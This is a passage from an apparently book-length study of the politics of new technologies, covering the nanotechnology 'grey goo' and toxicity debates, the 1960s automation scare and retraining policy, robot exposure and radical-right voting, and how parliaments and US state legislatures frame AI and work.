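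ETC Group took this to mean that molecular manufacturing was more dangerous without self-replication than with it. The passage it quoted doesn't go that far, but it treats deliberate weapons as a much greater danger than an accident. Reporters had assumed that correcting half of the original concern resolved all of it.

ETC Group noticed the omission but did little with it. It complained that Drexler and Phoenix had not drawn attention to nanobiotechnology, the combination of living and nonliving material at the nanoscale, and devoted the next pages to DNA robots and viruses engineered to grow wires. Its conclusion mentioned defense only in a list of subjects that governments should evaluate. The group did not repeat its demand of the previous year to stop molecular manufacturing even in laboratories.

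Meanwhile, toxic particles had become a promising subject for campaigners. A substance that is harmless in bulk can behave differently below about 100 nanometers, and safety limits based on weight may then be inadequate. ETC Group reported that buckyballs, hollow molecules of 60 carbon atoms, had damaged the brains of fish. Later work on another species suggested that a leftover solvent might have caused much of the harm. ETC Group also reported that the insurer Swiss Re wanted governments to take precautions. These risks came from products already on sale, made by companies that campaigners could name.

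ETC Group's largest demand was an international treaty on new technologies in general. Its *NanoGeoPolitics* (2005) described a United Nations body that would watch for important technologies 10 to 20 years before they reached the market, with a committee that could recommend dismissing, delaying or spreading each one. Such a body could have examined molecular weapons. The group expected negotiations and ratification to take eight to ten years, but governments never began negotiating.

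### The same people, the same arguments

Other activists brought existing arguments to nanotechnology. Plows and Reinsborough (2008), in *Nanobiotechnology and Ethics*, conducted interviews and fieldwork among British campaigners between 2003 and 2006 and found that the networks taking up nanotechnology had often fought nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They repeated their earlier complaints that companies set the direction of research, that patents turned shared knowledge into private property, and that experts kept the public out of decisions. Feminists and disability-rights campaigners objected to the idea of "enhancing" human bodies. Plows and Reinsborough called the common theme "the politics of technology". Many of the activists admitted that nanotechnology itself confused them.

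Runaway machines were not among the main themes they listed. The military uses that came up were mostly surveillance and germ warfare. Plows and Reinsborough chose groups already inclined to criticize new technology, so their evidence concerns campaigners and not the wider public, but it does show that the campaigners' frame existed before nanotechnology became an issue.

In December 2004, activists dressed as angels disrupted a nanotechnology business conference in Buckinghamshire, England. They called themselves The Heavenly Righteous Opposed to Nanotech Greed and presented a "can of worms" award to a man who had previously worked for Monsanto. Three days later, protesters occupied the site of a planned nanotechnology research center in Grenoble, France. According to ETC Group, the nanotechnology industry had also hired several public relations specialists who had earlier defended genetically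 modified crops.

### Scientists reject the machine

By the time these activists organized, leading scientists had already dismissed Drexler's ideas. The best-known was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs. In Scientific American in September 2001, he argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat, because they would be made of atoms and there would be no room around a chemical reaction for all the fingers needed to control it. They would also be too sticky, since their atoms would bond to the atom they were supposed to release. He concluded that self-replicating mechanical robots of this size were "simply not possible in our world".

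Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that would handle single atoms. His assemblers would bring reactive molecules together, as enzymes and other machinery in living cells do. Chemical & Engineering News published an exchange between them in December 2003, in which Smalley answered that enzymes need water and cannot make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler said his machines would work dry, more like a factory than a cell. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of having scared children. The remark suggests he was defending the field's reputation as well as disputing Drexler's chemistry.

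The field had a lot of money at stake. Smalley was an early supporter of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which has coordinated US government nanotechnology research since 2001. Its promoters called nanotechnology the "next industrial revolution". In *Settling into the midstream*, the political scientist Christopher Bosso (2016) considers such claims essential to winning funds. Drexler made similarly grand promises but also warned of a catastrophe. Scientists and officials also feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food. Mihail Roco, who directed the initiative, told Phillips in 2003 that it was too early to discuss speculative risks.

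Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act that year. The act required research on the technology's effects on society. According to the historian Cyrus Mody in *The larger world of nano* (2008), this was largely to help scientists counter Joy and Crichton. The House had voted for a study of whether Drexler's idea, molecular manufacturing, was feasible, but the final law instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", a term that also covers the ordinary chemistry by which molecules arrange themselves. Drexler's supporters blamed the change on lobbying by the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group.

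But another clause of the law kept some of the original concern by requiring a study of responsible development that would consider self-replicating machines, their release into nature and defensive technologies. The National Research Council did the study and reported in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing would be able to do. It recommended experiments to find out. The council was more open to the possibility than Smalley, but Congress did not respond with a program to control the risks.

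The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. Newspapers had reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo, but in July 2004 he wrote that he had never used the phrase and that self-replicating machines belonged in science fiction. The academies published their report later that month and dealt with grey goo in an annex, where they found no evidence that anyone would develop such machines in the foreseeable future. They recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, that factories and laboratories handle them as hazardous, and that a scientific committee check them before companies put them in consumer products. They rejected a moratorium, which disappointed the activists Plows and Reinsborough studied.

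The order of events makes scientists a more likely cause of the self-replicating machine's disappearance than campaigners. Smalley published his attack before ETC Group called for a moratorium on nanoparticles in mid-2002, and in 2003 ETC Group was still asking for stronger action on molecular manufacturing than either Congress or the Royal Society ever did. It probably dropped that demand partly because, after the experts' criticism, defending grey goo could have made officials less willing to listen to its warnings about sunscreen.

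ETC Group itself later charged that public relations advisers wanted to confine debate to nanoparticles and exclude nanobiotechnology, because industry and governments preferred to discuss products already on the market or a few years away. ETC Group opposed the industry, but Roco's comment and the Royal Society's recommendations are consistent with its charge. A preference for discussing near-term products would also exclude the weapons Drexler described.

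Public opinion does not explain the choice of toxicity. Mody reports a survey from 2007 that put the same possible harms to 1,015 American adults and 363 leading nanotechnology researchers:

| Possible harm from nanotechnology | Public | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 30% |
| Loss of American jobs | 38% | 6% |
| An arms race | 33% | 15% |
| New health problems | 20% | 30% |

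The public worried more about an arms race than about health, while the researchers worried more about health. People who ticked "arms race" on a list may not have been thinking of Drexler's factories. Still, a worry that resembled one half of the original concern had more public support than the health risks on which officials and campaigners spent their time. Mody suggests that natural scientists concentrate on the risks they can study in a laboratory. They can test whether particles damage a lung, but they have no comparable test for an arms race.

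### How strong was the original concern?

Perhaps grey goo disappeared because it was a weak idea. Nobody has built an assembler. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides, whom ETC Group quoted in 2003, pointed out that engineers did not know how to make a self-replicating machine of any size. Drexler's own revision weakened the scenario more, because it removed the reason to build free-living replicators. If nanofactories work better, a plague of replicators would require someone to deliberately design replicators that could find food and energy in the wild.

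Physical limits would also slow such a plague. In 2000 Robert Freitas, a researcher sympathetic to Drexler, calculated how much heat replicators would give off while consuming the living world. If they took about 20 months, they would warm the planet by roughly four degrees Celsius. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect. His result makes the two-day catastrophe implausible.

These arguments do not settle whether nanotechnology weapons are possible. If Smalley was right about the chemistry, they are not, because a nanofactory would need assemblers. But Freitas's heat limit does not apply to weapons that never replicate, and Drexler's revision was meant to make the factories easier to build. Nobody settled the dispute by experiment, and the most careful official study left the question open, but attention moved away anyway. Runaway replication comes fairly close to being a danger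 that proved small, but experts set aside the arms race along with it, mostly without examining it separately.

### Particles, rules and few protesters

The toxicity campaign had some success. Bosso cites figures showing that American spending on research into the environmental, health and safety effects of nanotechnology rose from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, when total spending on the technology was about $1.7 billion. Earlier official totals are doubtful. The government claimed to have spent $68 million on this research in 2006, but Mody reports that a project at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars found this figure to be $55 million too high.

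Researchers also found a real hazard. In 2003 ETC Group quoted an engineer who asked whether carbon nanotubes, which are tiny hollow fibers, might be the next asbestos. In 2008 scientists reported that long nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage in mice, and in 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type as possibly carcinogenic to humans. Since 2013 the European Union has required cosmetics labels to identify nanomaterials, and France has required companies to register the nanoparticles they make or import. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency got little information from a voluntary program it ran in 2008 and 2009. Congress strengthened the general law on toxic chemicals in 2016, and Bosso names the arrival of new nanomaterials as one reason the change had broad support.

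Nanotechnology provoked little mass protest. In 2010 an alarming AOL News investigation of nanoparticles worried the industry's promoters but attracted little public notice. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund were cautiously hopeful that nanotechnology could help clean up pollution. France was the main exception. The journal editorial *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* describes fierce national controversy there from 2005 to 2009, with militant protests and conflicts over the official public debates. The dispute had subsided by 2013.

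An experiment by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues suggests that a larger political division was possible. "Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology" (2009) reports the responses of more than 1,800 American adults, most of whom knew little or nothing about the subject. One group read a short, balanced text about nanotechnology's possible benefits and risks, and the other received no such information. Everyone then judged whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

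Kahan's team also measured people's values, using scales based on Douglas and Wildavsky's theory of risk. Among people who had not read the text, values made little difference. Among those who had read it, people who favored free markets and traditional authority became more likely to emphasize the benefits, while egalitarians with a strong sense of collective responsibility became more likely to emphasize the risks. Earlier surveys had found that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it better, so promoters hoped that education would win support. Kahan's team suggested instead that the people who had chosen to learn about nanotechnology were those who already liked technology.

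In the nuclear debate, elites spent years teaching the public how reactors related to its values, whereas participants in Kahan's experiment began dividing along similar lines after reading a short text. But the experiment measured immediate reactions to a subject that hardly anyone was discussing, and the division it produced never became a feature of American politics. No party or large movement took up nanotechnology, so most people had no occasion to take a side.

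Bosso gives the best explanation of why no lasting coalition formed around nanotechnology itself. He reviewed nearly 90 papers on governing nanotechnology, published between 2003 and 2013. The early ones stressed how new and revolutionary it was and how to avoid the fate of genetically modified food. Later ones focused on gaps in safety data and weaknesses in existing chemical law. The subject split up by use. A coating that kills bacteria counts legally as a pesticide, and a particle that carries medicine to the brain counts as a drug. Each use already had its own regulators and advocacy groups, so Bosso did not expect such a coalition to form.

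On this account, existing law absorbed nanotechnology at least as much as any movement did. American environmental statutes from the 1970s had categories for a toxic powder but none for a factory that might one day build weapons. Bosso thinks neither citizens nor governments are well equipped to plan for distant dangers that may never occur. But his review left out research on public opinion, and the arms-race figures suggest that citizens were more willing to worry about such dangers than officials were to study them.

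A few researchers continued to study nanotechnology weapons. In 2008, a group at Oxford informally surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate was a 5 percent chance that weapons made by molecular nanotechnology would cause human extinction by 2100, the same as for superintelligent AI, and a 0.5 percent chance that a nanotechnology accident would. Drexler later joined the institute that had organized the conference, and in 2019 it published his long report on the risks of advanced AI.

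## Automation, from the 1960s scare to the politics of robots

Automation threatened people who already had a political coalition, unlike nanotechnology, which never acquired a lasting one. American unions had about 17 million members in the mid-1950s, when "automation" became a common word for machinery that runs with little human attention. A scientist had tried to warn the unions about such machinery several years earlier.

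### Wiener's letter

In August 1949 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and a large company had asked him whether it should start making devices that control other machines. In the letter, published online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he said he would have recommended building a small, cheap, fast computer and connecting it to photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments. The computer would turn shafts that operated machinery, and sensors would report the shafts' positions back to it.

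Manufacturers could mass-produce such a computer and program it for different jobs. Wiener thought it would lead to factories without employees, and gave the automobile assembly line as an example. Unlike earlier machines, which had replaced human energy, these would replace human judgment. Under the existing industrial system, he wrote, the resulting unemployment "can only be disastrous". He guessed that the crisis would come in 10 to 20 years, or within two if a war took workers into the armed forces and industry hurried to replace them.

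Wiener had refused to advise the company, but he expected somebody else to give it the same idea. He therefore proposed to Reuther that the union either help produce the machines and keep the profits for workers, or try to suppress the technology altogether. He promised to support either course.

Reuther answered with interest and later met Wiener, but according to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, nothing like the joint planning Wiener wanted came of it. Time magazine noted that people had dismissed Wiener as an alarmist.

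### Unions, civil rights and the Triple Revolution

Union leaders came to worry about automation in the 1950s but handled it mainly through collective bargaining. Kremen's *MDTA*, a history of federal retraining policy, lists what they asked employers for: longer vacations, a shorter work week, larger pensions, earlier retirement and the right to transfer to other plants. Unions had wanted most of these things before anyone talked about automation. In 1959 the meatpacking company Armour agreed to pay up to $500,000 into an "automation fund" for retraining. In 1960 the West Coast longshoremen's union let employers bring in new cargo-handling methods in return for about $29 million in pensions and wage guarantees.

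These agreements protected people who already had union jobs. Walter Buckingham, an expert on industrial management, told Congress that the typical victim of automation was someone a company never hired, and a union contract could do little for that person.

Many of those people were Black. Howard Bowen, the chairman of a national commission on automation, wrote in his introduction to its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), that cotton-picking machines and other farm machinery had pushed Black families off the land, and that they reached the cities just as factories were cutting the semiskilled jobs they could have got. In 1963 A. Philip Randolph, who led a railroad porters' union and the March on Washington for Jobs and Freedom, told the marchers that a fair employment law would be of little use if automation destroyed millions of jobs. The march demanded a federal program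 to train and place every unemployed worker. Automation made the civil rights movement's old demand for jobs more urgent, but discrimination remained its main grievance.

In March 1964 a group of activists, professors and writers sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The title referred to simultaneous revolutions in automation, nuclear weapons and human rights. Dissent's *The Triple Revolution* lists among the signers Bayard Rustin, who organized the 1963 March on Washington, and Ralph Helstein, whose packinghouse workers' union had bargained with Armour over automation. Michael Harrington, who wrote a famous book on poverty, also signed.

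The memorandum used the word "cybernation" for the combination of computers and self-regulating machines. Such a system could produce almost unlimited goods with little human labor, but most people could buy goods only if they had jobs. The signers concluded that society should guarantee everyone "an adequate income as a matter of right" (quoted in Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*), and they wanted public planning to manage the change. Robert Theobald, an economist who helped write the memorandum, argued in *Cybernation and Human Rights* (1964) that cybernation was completely new, not a continuation of the previous 150 years of industrial change.

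Wiener had suggested that workers either own the machines or stop them. The signers of the memorandum accepted the machines and wanted what the machines produced to be shared. *Beyond Automation* (1964), an article in the socialist magazine Monthly Review, agreed with most of the memorandum's analysis but drew the more radical conclusion that capitalism could not solve the problem, because it tied income to employment while eliminating the need for workers.

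### The retraining law changes its purpose

Congress had acted before the memorandum appeared. American unemployment had stayed high after the recessions of the 1950s, and economists disagreed about why. *Structural* economists thought the unemployed lacked the skills for the available jobs or lived too far from them, so more spending would mostly raise prices. *Aggregate* economists blamed too little spending by consumers, businesses and the government. If the structural economists were right, retraining was the obvious remedy.

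Retraining also appealed to political opponents for different reasons. According to Kremen, liberals saw it as a way to rescue people from unemployment, while conservatives hoped it would shorten the unemployment rolls and enlarge the productive workforce. The vocational education lobby had an interest too. A Pennsylvania education official drafted an early version of the law at the Washington headquarters of the American Vocational Association. That version limited retraining to unemployed heads of families who were over 30 and had worked for at least five years, a description that broadly fits a laid-off factory worker.

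President John F. Kennedy signed the Manpower Development and Training Act on March 15, 1962. His *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Manpower Development and Training Act* (1962) called it perhaps the most significant employment law since 1946. *Public Law 87-415* (1962) directed the Secretary of Labor to promote ways to prevent or ease automation's harm to workers. But Eli Ginzberg, the economist who chaired the law's advisory committee, recalls in *MDTA and CETA* (1996) that the White House had refused to let the law create any jobs.

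The program at first concentrated on applicants with at least three years of work experience, because officials assumed automation was causing the rise in unemployment. Within a year, researchers at the Labor Department noticed that many applicants had very little education or skill. Congress and the department then extended the program to young people who had left school, older workers, families in poverty, prisoners and, eventually, veterans of the Vietnam War. Each change gave the program new supporters. Local organizations ran courses, and some large aerospace companies bid for contracts to run Job Corps centers, which trained poor young people under a related law.

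Ginzberg also tells a story suggesting that the program had a second purpose from the beginning. Vice President Lyndon Johnson told the committee in 1962 that he had persuaded conservative Southern senators to vote for the act because it would help poor Black Southerners support themselves. In return, the administration had promised not to publicize that goal.

The retraining act is therefore a case of absorption in which the original beneficiaries lost their priority, though it is hard to show that they lost much else. The change began while unemployment was still above 5 percent, so officials did not wait for displaced workers to find new jobs, but they were responding to the people who actually applied. A more serious weakness was that the average trainee got only 22 weeks of instruction, and almost half the budget went on living allowances. Ginzberg considered 22 weeks much too short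 to make trainees competitive even for entry-level jobs, whatever had put them out of work. In 1973 Congress replaced the act with a broader program controlled mostly by local officials.

### The automation commission

In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to determine how automation was affecting employment. Its 14 members included Reuther and two other union leaders, the civil rights leader Whitney Young, the economist Robert Solow, and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

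The commission examined output per hour of work for signs of a technological revolution. In the private economy, it had grown by 2 percent a year before 1947 and 3.2 percent afterwards. Outside farming, growth had sped up less, from 2 to 2.5 percent. The members concluded that technical progress had sped up but had not broken with the past, and was unlikely to do so in the next decade. They had some confidence in this forecast because a study of 20 major inventions showed that, since the Second World War, a discovery had typically taken 14 years to reach the market. Most inventions that would matter by 1975 were therefore already visible.

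The commission's explanation of unemployment was arithmetical. If each worker produces more every year and the number of workers also grows, total output has to grow fast enough to employ them all. Unemployment falls only when

growth in output > growth in output per hour + growth in the labor force − decline in hours worked per person.

Between 1953 and 1960 output grew too slowly to keep unemployment from rising. The commission calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have been enough. After 1960, with help from a large tax cut in 1964, output grew by more than 4.5 percent a year and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent, although companies were still automating. Technology determined which workers lost their jobs, but the number of people out of work and the length of their unemployment depended on demand. This record was good evidence against the structural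 economists' account of the 1950s, but not against Wiener's prediction, which concerned machines that nobody had yet built.

Despite this calm diagnosis, the commission's proposals were ambitious. It wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, starting with about $2 billion for 500,000 jobs in hospitals, schools, parks and other public services. It recommended 14 years of free public education, a national computer system to match workers with jobs, and a permanent program to help families who had to move to find work. It also asked Congress to study a guaranteed minimum income.

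In their comments in the report, the members connected automation to older disagreements. Reuther and his allies complained that the report lacked urgency, and called for the kind of national economic planning they admired in Western Europe. Philip Sporn, an electric power executive, thought the report included too little about the benefits of technology. He even objected to a permanent citizens' panel to discuss national goals, because he considered the panel a threat to a free society.

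In December 1966 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books praised the proposals but thought the commission had avoided the main question. The reviewer imagined a commission on the employment of horses, meeting in 1907. It would have found that the number of working horses had risen for as long as anyone could remember and that they ate better every year, and predicted more of the same. The United States had about 20 million horses in 1910. Cars, trucks and tractors then took over their work, and no amount of government spending could have prevented it. People, unlike horses, can vote, so the reviewer expected the real conflict to be over how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines. The commission could not answer this objection with its growth arithmetic, which assumed that extra spending would always create jobs for people.

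### From guaranteed income to welfare reform

"The Triple Revolution" called for a guaranteed income because it predicted that jobs would disappear. The commission rejected that prediction but still recommended studying the policy. Its members wrote, "Our concern here is for economic progress, not fear of technological change." They explained that many people could not work because of age, disability or family circumstances, and that the country had become rich enough to support them.

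The commission had in mind a *negative income tax*, under which families below a certain income would receive a payment instead of paying tax. The payment would shrink gradually as they earned more. Existing welfare programs typically cut a family's benefits by a dollar for every dollar it earned, so taking a job often left the family no better off. The commission cited cost estimates ranging from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending on how generous the payments were. The idea's best-known advocate was the free-market economist Milton Friedman, who wanted to give poor people money without telling them how to spend it.

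By 1968 the guaranteed income had become part of the welfare debate. Johnson appointed another commission to study income support for the poor, and in November 1969 it recommended a negative income tax for everyone. President Richard Nixon had already proposed a more limited version that August. His Family Assistance Plan would have paid $1,600 a year to a family of four with no other income and required most adults who could work to accept a job or training. The House passed the plan in 1970, but it failed in the Senate. Conservatives thought it too generous, while welfare recipients' organizations and some liberals thought it too small.

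Congress later enacted parts of the idea. In 1972 it guaranteed a minimum income to poor people who were elderly, blind or disabled. In 1975 it created the earned income tax credit, which supplements low wages and has helped millions of families. But the credit pays nothing to a person with no earnings, so it does not help someone who has permanently lost work to a machine. By then the policy was no longer a response to the danger the 1964 memorandum described.

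### Why the alarm ended

The fall in unemployment explains the end of the automation scare better than absorption does. The alarm peaked in 1964, when more than 5 percent of the workforce was unemployed. The rate averaged 3.8 percent in 1966 and 3.5 percent in 1969. Bowen observed in his introduction that public concerns had changed even during the commission's short life, as the tax cut took effect and military spending on Vietnam grew. Wiener had guessed that a crisis would come in 10 to 20 years, which meant between 1959 and 1969, but by the end of that period employers were short of workers. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* still credits him with a narrower success, since more than one million factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union.

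None of the coalitions had a reason to drop the subject. Unions still wanted protection for displaced workers, and civil rights leaders still wanted public jobs, but they turned to other arguments because fear of permanent unemployment no longer persuaded many people. Absorption does help explain why training programs, tax credits and pension agreements outlasted the automation scare, since they had supporters who did not depend on it.

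High unemployment returned in the 1970s, reaching 9 percent in 1975, but the automation scare was much weaker than it had been in the 1960s. Politicians and voters had more obvious causes to blame, especially oil prices and inflation. The commission's account may also have made economists slower to take technological unemployment seriously. No one had properly studied the possibility of machines that could do almost any job, because Congress had asked the commission to look only one decade ahead.

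### How workers exposed to robots vote

Fear of automation became politically important again in the 2010s. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that industrial robots had reduced employment and wages in the American areas most exposed to them. In Europe, researchers asked whether robots were also increasing support for radical-right parties, which combine nationalism with opposition to immigration.

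Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, estimated which occupations each person would probably have had in the labor market that existed before robots spread. They did this because a person's current job is a poor guide to exposure, since a robot may already have pushed that person out of a factory and into another workplace, such as a warehouse. They combined this estimate with a score for how easily machines could do each occupation and with how fast that person's country was adopting robots in a given year.

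People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right. This result held after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing social status, traditional values and the effects of globalization.

The same researchers' working paper, *We Were the Robots* (2019), makes a stronger case that robots were a cause. It covers elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016, using both official district results and surveys of individuals. It measures a region's exposure by its industries before robots arrived, since a region that made cars would get more robots than one that relied on tourism. A country's own robot purchases might depend on local conditions that also affect how people vote, so the researchers predicted those purchases from the pace of robot adoption in other countries, a technique economists call an *instrumental variable*.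 More exposed regions and individuals still gave more support to nationalist and radical-right parties.

This design supports a causal conclusion, but less firmly than an experiment would, because it assumes that old industrial regions did not turn to the right for some other reason that coincided with the spread of robots. Piero Stanig, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the study documents one of many processes behind the rise of these parties (*Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*).

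Losing work to a robot does not obviously push a person to the right. In the 1960s, the Americans who took up automation as a political issue mostly belonged to unions and the left. Stanig suspected that the decline of unions partly explained the shift to the right. Later data from 15 countries showed that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, mostly because jobs moved out of unionized industries. Robots may therefore have threatened workers while also weakening the unions that had once told them what to demand in response. This is still a hypothesis, since the data do not show that the same workers would have voted for the left if they had kept their unions.

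Italo Colantone was more hopeful about the future. He told Bocconi University, where he works, that companies that buy robots tend to be successful and could, at least in principle, fund redistribution.

### Whom workers blame

The political scientist Nicole Wu proposed that workers blame foreigners for damage that machines have done. She compared the views of about 2,650 Americans in a national survey from the 2016 election with an estimate of how likely computers were to take over each person's occupation. Workers at higher risk were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after she accounted for party, education, age, nationalism and competition from imports. In one version of her analysis, these controls cut the association between automation risk and opposition to trade by about half, and the association between risk and wanting less immigration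 by about a fifth. That version showed no clear link between risk and views on moving jobs abroad.

Wu's evidence is a correlation. People in jobs that computers can do may differ from other workers in ways the survey did not record, so it cannot show whether the risk to their jobs shaped their views. The survey does show that automation figured little in politics at the time. Only 3 of 3,650 answers to its question about the most important problem facing the country mentioned automation or technology.

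Politicians have reasons to talk about trade and immigration rather than automation. A tariff or a border wall sounds like a remedy, while few voters want to give up computers. Foreigners are also easier to blame than machines. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that moving jobs abroad angers people because an identifiable group of outsiders gains from it, whereas automation benefits no such group. Their evidence, from experiments and observed behavior, is consistent with Ketelaars' finding that protesters respond to frames that blame somebody in particular.

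In three experiments, the political scientist Baobao Zhang tested whether workers oppose immigration because they misunderstand what threatens their jobs. The experiments gave some Americans information about automation and the jobs it was likely to eliminate. This convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not reduce their opposition to globalization or increase support for policies to prepare workers for new technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the larger risk.

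Because Zhang assigned the information at random, her experiment shows the causal effect of reading it in a survey, not the effect of losing a job. Her result counts against the simplest version of Wu's explanation. People may already have had other reasons to oppose immigration, or the habit of blaming foreigners may be too strong for one short text to change.

Other experiments have moved opinion. One described in Naked Capitalism's *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) found that fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution. It also made them more inclined to join a union than to learn new skills or change occupation, which is close to what Reuther would have advised. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that Americans and Germans worried less after seeing scientific findings about automation's likely effects on jobs, but their policy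 preferences shifted in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs. An average effect close to zero could therefore hide opposing changes in different groups, although nobody has shown that this happened in Zhang's experiments.

*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) combined correlations with an experiment and found that most people thought well of new technology at work and did not want to slow it down. Those who worried about it did want to slow it down, but they showed little extra demand for compensation. The experiments' results therefore conflict on whether worried workers want money, and politicians cannot clearly tell from them what to offer.

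### AI and work in 33 parliaments

Parties have begun to choose their positions anyway. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words related to AI and automation, then used a Google Gemini model to identify which speeches were about work and how they presented the subject. They did not give the model the speaker's party. It agreed with the main human coder on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8 percent of a test sample.

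Of all those speeches, 5,317 dealt with AI and work. The subject's share of speeches rose from about 0.2 percent in 2023 to about 0.6 percent in early 2026. Party families differed little in how often they raised it, so none has yet claimed it by talking about it more.

Parties differed sharply over whether AI was a threat or an opportunity for workers. Among radical-left speeches that took a clear view of AI's effect on work, about nine in ten presented it as a threat, and fewer than one in three mentioned an opportunity. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity in roughly 80 to 86 percent of such speeches and threat in about a third. Social democrats mentioned both about equally often, and greens mentioned threat more often than opportunity.

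Chueri and Törnberg also counted what speakers wanted governments to do:

| Response | Share of all responses | Most common subject within it |
|---|---|---|
| Support and invest in AI | 55.2% | economic growth and national investment (39.1%) |
| Regulate or restrict AI | 21.8% | copyright, creative work and the media (36.1%) |
| Train people | 20.6% | retraining employees (45.6%) |
| Compensate people who lose out | 2.3% | income support (64.0%) |

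Only the radical left preferred regulating AI to supporting it. Greens divided about evenly. Social democrats, the traditional allies of organized labor, leaned toward support, although unions are now among the groups pressing for limits on AI at work. All party families mentioned training at similar rates. Training suits both people who want more machines and people who fear them, which is also why retraining was easy to agree on in 1962.

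The guaranteed income of the 1960s has almost disappeared from parliamentary debate. Chueri and Törnberg found only 125 calls for compensation of any kind, including basic income, unemployment insurance and shorter working hours. They suggest that AI may not yet have produced a stable group of losers large enough to organize for such policies. When speakers requested regulation, they most often raised copyright, an old concern of publishers and artists that AI has revived. Only 27.2 percent of the regulatory content concerned protecting workers from displacement.

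The radical right's position is the most surprising, given the evidence that robots have increased its vote. Its speakers talked about AI much as the mainstream right did, stressing national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind other countries. If Anelli and his colleagues are right, these parties have gained votes from automation without having to make demands about it, because they could offer workers exposed to it their existing policies on immigration and trade. However, the two studies cover different years and technologies. Industrial robots replaced factory workers, while AI can also do office work.

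Party speeches are also not laws, and parties may change their tone when they win office. Chueri and Törnberg found that, after accounting for country, year and party family, governing parties were more likely to call AI an opportunity and opposition parties more likely to call it a threat. These are correlations, and Chueri and Törnberg expect that visible job losses could change the pattern, including by leading the radical right to take up the subject.

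## AI in American party politics

American legislators mostly agreed about AI before party politics began to divide them. Between 2019 and 2022, state legislatures considered about 150 bills on AI and similar software, and some won strong support from both parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) investigates how that agreement came about and why it began to break down.

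A survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 drew responses from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all state legislators, and people who answer a survey about AI probably care more about it than their colleagues do, so the survey is weak evidence about legislators in general. The study also covered the testimony and votes behind AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

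They identified four triggers that can turn a new subject into a party dispute:

- *Problem definition* is what a bill's supporters say is wrong. In the survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. In the legislatures, that agreement tended to fail once supporters named racial discrimination as the risk.
- The *policy tool* is what a law would make people do. Formal government regulation appealed to 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans.
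- *Participants* are the groups that testify and lobby. Republicans gave private companies much more weight than Democrats did, but both parties were equally willing to hear academics on specific questions.
- The *policy subsystem* is the field in which legislators place the bill. The risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits for 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans. For self-driving cars the figures were 28 and 31 percent.

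Because AI has uses in almost every field, the sponsor of an AI bill often has some choice about which policy field to place it in. Jacobson and colleagues call this *subsystem shopping*, or pursuing a policy in whichever field the politics are most favorable. It resembles the better-known venue shopping, in which advocates choose between institutions such as a court and a committee.

### A bail bill in Idaho

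In 2019 Idaho passed HB 118, a law on the software courts use to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Reformers hoped such software would help replace cash bail.

The bill's supporters first warned that the software could discriminate by race. One legislator denied that it discriminated, and a representative of Idaho's defense lawyers said the danger was theoretical, while cash bail was already unfair to people without money. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then redefined the problem, arguing that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor.

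The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias, which would have been hard to establish. The final law instead made the documents behind the software public, with no exception for trade secrets.

The American Bail Coalition was the most important participant. It represents companies that insure bail and lose business when courts release people without it, and its director helped draft and amend the bill. Republicans who might have resisted regulation therefore heard an established industry ask for it. In Yandle's model, the coalition was the bootlegger, and everyone could cite transparency as a respectable reason to support the bill.

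The American Civil Liberties Union helped move the bill into another subsystem. Its representative described a lawsuit over software that Idaho had used in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The case interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it broadened the subject from criminal justice to the government's use of software in general. The bill had barely made it out of committee, but after the amendments it passed the legislature unanimously.

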